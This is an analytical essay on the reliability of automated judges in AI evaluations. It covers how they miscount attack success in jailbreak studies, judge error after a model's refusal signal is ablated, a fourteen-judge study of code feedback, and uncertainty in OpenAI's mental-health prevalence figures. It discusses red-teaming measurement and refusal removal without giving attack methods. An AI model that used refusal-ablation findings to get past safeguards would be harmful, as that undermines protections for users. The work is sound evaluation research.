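In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), two raters labelled 300 responses. The study excluded the 34 on which they disagreed, and only 97 of the rest had stored verdicts from the main judge. On these, the judge made five false positives and no misses. The paper does not give the number of harmful responses among the 97, but its figures for raw agreement (94.8%) and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance (0.90), imply between 39 and 53. Dividing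 3 by those counts gives an upper bound of 6% to 8% on the share of successes the judge misses, whereas dividing 3 by all 300 responses would have given 1%.

A third paper, *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, used a larger sample of 500.

| Paper | Human positives | Misses | Upper limit on miss rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SYNCHAIN* | 32 | 0 | 9% | 4 of 68 (6%) |
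| Bosco and Srinivasan | 39 to 53 | 0 | 6% to 8% | 5 of 44 to 58 (9% to 11%) |
| *SARSteer* | 186 | 3 | 4% | 43 of 314 (14%) |

All three papers conclude that their judges, if anything, overstate attack success. This is true when successes are rare, but many of the ASRs in *SYNCHAIN* are above 90%. At a true ASR of 95%, a 6% false positive rate adds only 0.3 percentage points, while a 9% miss rate would subtract more than 8. Finding zero misses among 32 successes isn't enough to determine the direction of the bias at such high ASRs.

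The conclusion is safer for *SARSteer*. With the error rates in its sample, the judge would overstate any true ASR below about 89%. However, in all 43 false positives, the model refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. A defence that makes a model give more of these answers would produce more false positives and look weaker than it is.

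Bosco and Srinivasan found what looks like differential error of this kind. In the model RWKV-6, they compared removing the internal signal they believe controls refusal with removing a random signal.

| | Judge's ASR | Human raters' ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal removed | 54.7% | 60.7% (17 of 28) |
| Random signal removed | 32.3% | 5.9% (1 of 17) |

The human samples are small, but 1 of 17 is still hard to reconcile with 32.3%. The judge's rate seems to have been roughly right for one condition and far too high for the other, which shrank the measured effect from about 55 points to 22. The validation could not reveal this error because its 97 responses came from a different model.

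Other recent checks cover only one kind of error. In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026), the conference organisers used a language model to score the overlap between pairs of submissions, and reviewed the top-scoring pairs to measure precision. They suspected that recall was "rather low", because some pairs they rejected after a separate review had scored only 2 out of 5. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that human reviewers always agreed when its judge found no harm in a case, and calls the judge's "no" reliable. But the judge found harm far too often, so it overestimates the share of harmful cases.

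A judge's false positives and false negatives can also nearly cancel. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge detected invented code with 93% recall and 89% precision on 138 labelled responses, so its estimated rate on that set was only about 4% higher, in relative terms, than the rate from human labels.

### Fourteen judges and 366 programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines a task where the positive label is very common. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled all the comments from six of the models and judged between 86.5% and 95.4% of them valid.

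Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%, so they accepted more than three quarters of the invalid comments along with nearly all the valid ones. Their rates could still look accurate. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has its crossover at 95%, close to the true rates, and would report 94.5% for a model whose true rate is 92.8%. It would be much worse at comparing models, because its J is only 0.21 and the 9-point gap between the best and worst models would shrink to 2 points.

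The largest error by a single judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points. It rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments as valid when the true share was 92.8%. A majority vote of the 14 judges still had a maximum error of 14.8 points, mainly because almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the required format. Repairing many of these verdicts reduced the maximum error to 4.8 points. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced it to 2.8 points, although choosing the threshold of four required human labels. Voting could not identify the 26% of invalid comments that all 14 judges accepted.

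*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much a panel's value can depend on the task. Three judges agreed closely (correlations of about 0.9) on whether a review had found an error the researchers had planted, since they could check it against a list. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges decided whether other complaints in a review were justified. The study's false positive rates for AI reviewers are based on this second set of judgments.

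Jain and colleagues also tried a correction that uses all the judges at once. Each of the 14 judges reports a rate for each of the 14 models, and each of these 196 rates should follow the misclassification formula. The method fits 14 true rates and 28 judge error rates to these figures, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where they exist. With no human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. When the researchers calibrated on five labelled models and predicted the sixth, the error averaged 1.2 points.

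Five of the six true rates lie within 3 points of one another, which makes that result less impressive. Predicting each model's rate as the average of the other five, without any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The five calibration sets also contain roughly 5,000 labelled comments, whereas about 300 random labels from the new model would give an average error of about 1.2 points. The method's advantage is that a team can reuse old labels for every new model, if each judge's error rates stay the same. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may vary with the model that wrote the feedback, as they did in Fiedler's tests.

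### Prevalence figures from companies

Companies also publish rates from automated labels on real traffic, sometimes for extremely rare attributes. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress or dependence.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
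| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. In a footnote, it explains that the system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. OpenAI does not disclose how many conversations it sampled or had people check, the system's sensitivity or specificity, or any uncertainty interval. It also does not say whether the figures are raw or corrected.

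Without those details, the figures could be much too high or much too low. If 0.07% is a raw rate, a false positive rate of 0.035% would account for half of it. False positives could also accumulate over a week. If OpenAI counts a user whenever any message is flagged, and each user sends 100 messages a week, a false positive rate of 0.0005% per message would wrongly include about 0.05% of users.

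People could estimate the system's precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations, but misses are much harder to measure. If people checked 3,000 unflagged users and found no missed cases, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of unflagged users who were missed, which is larger than the published 0.07%. A company could reduce this problem by oversampling conversations that a simpler filter scores as suspicious and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, but cases that the filter scores low would remain hard to find.

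OpenAI had clinicians compare more than 1,800 responses from different models, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They judged the quality of the responses, not how common the conversations are. On difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI separately estimates that undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% to 80% after its latest update. The clinicians' ratings do not validate that estimate because the two results use different baselines and different conversations.

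OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its automated tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On one such set of difficult mental health conversations, the new model complied with OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, but the other 8% does not estimate the prevalence of failures in actual use.
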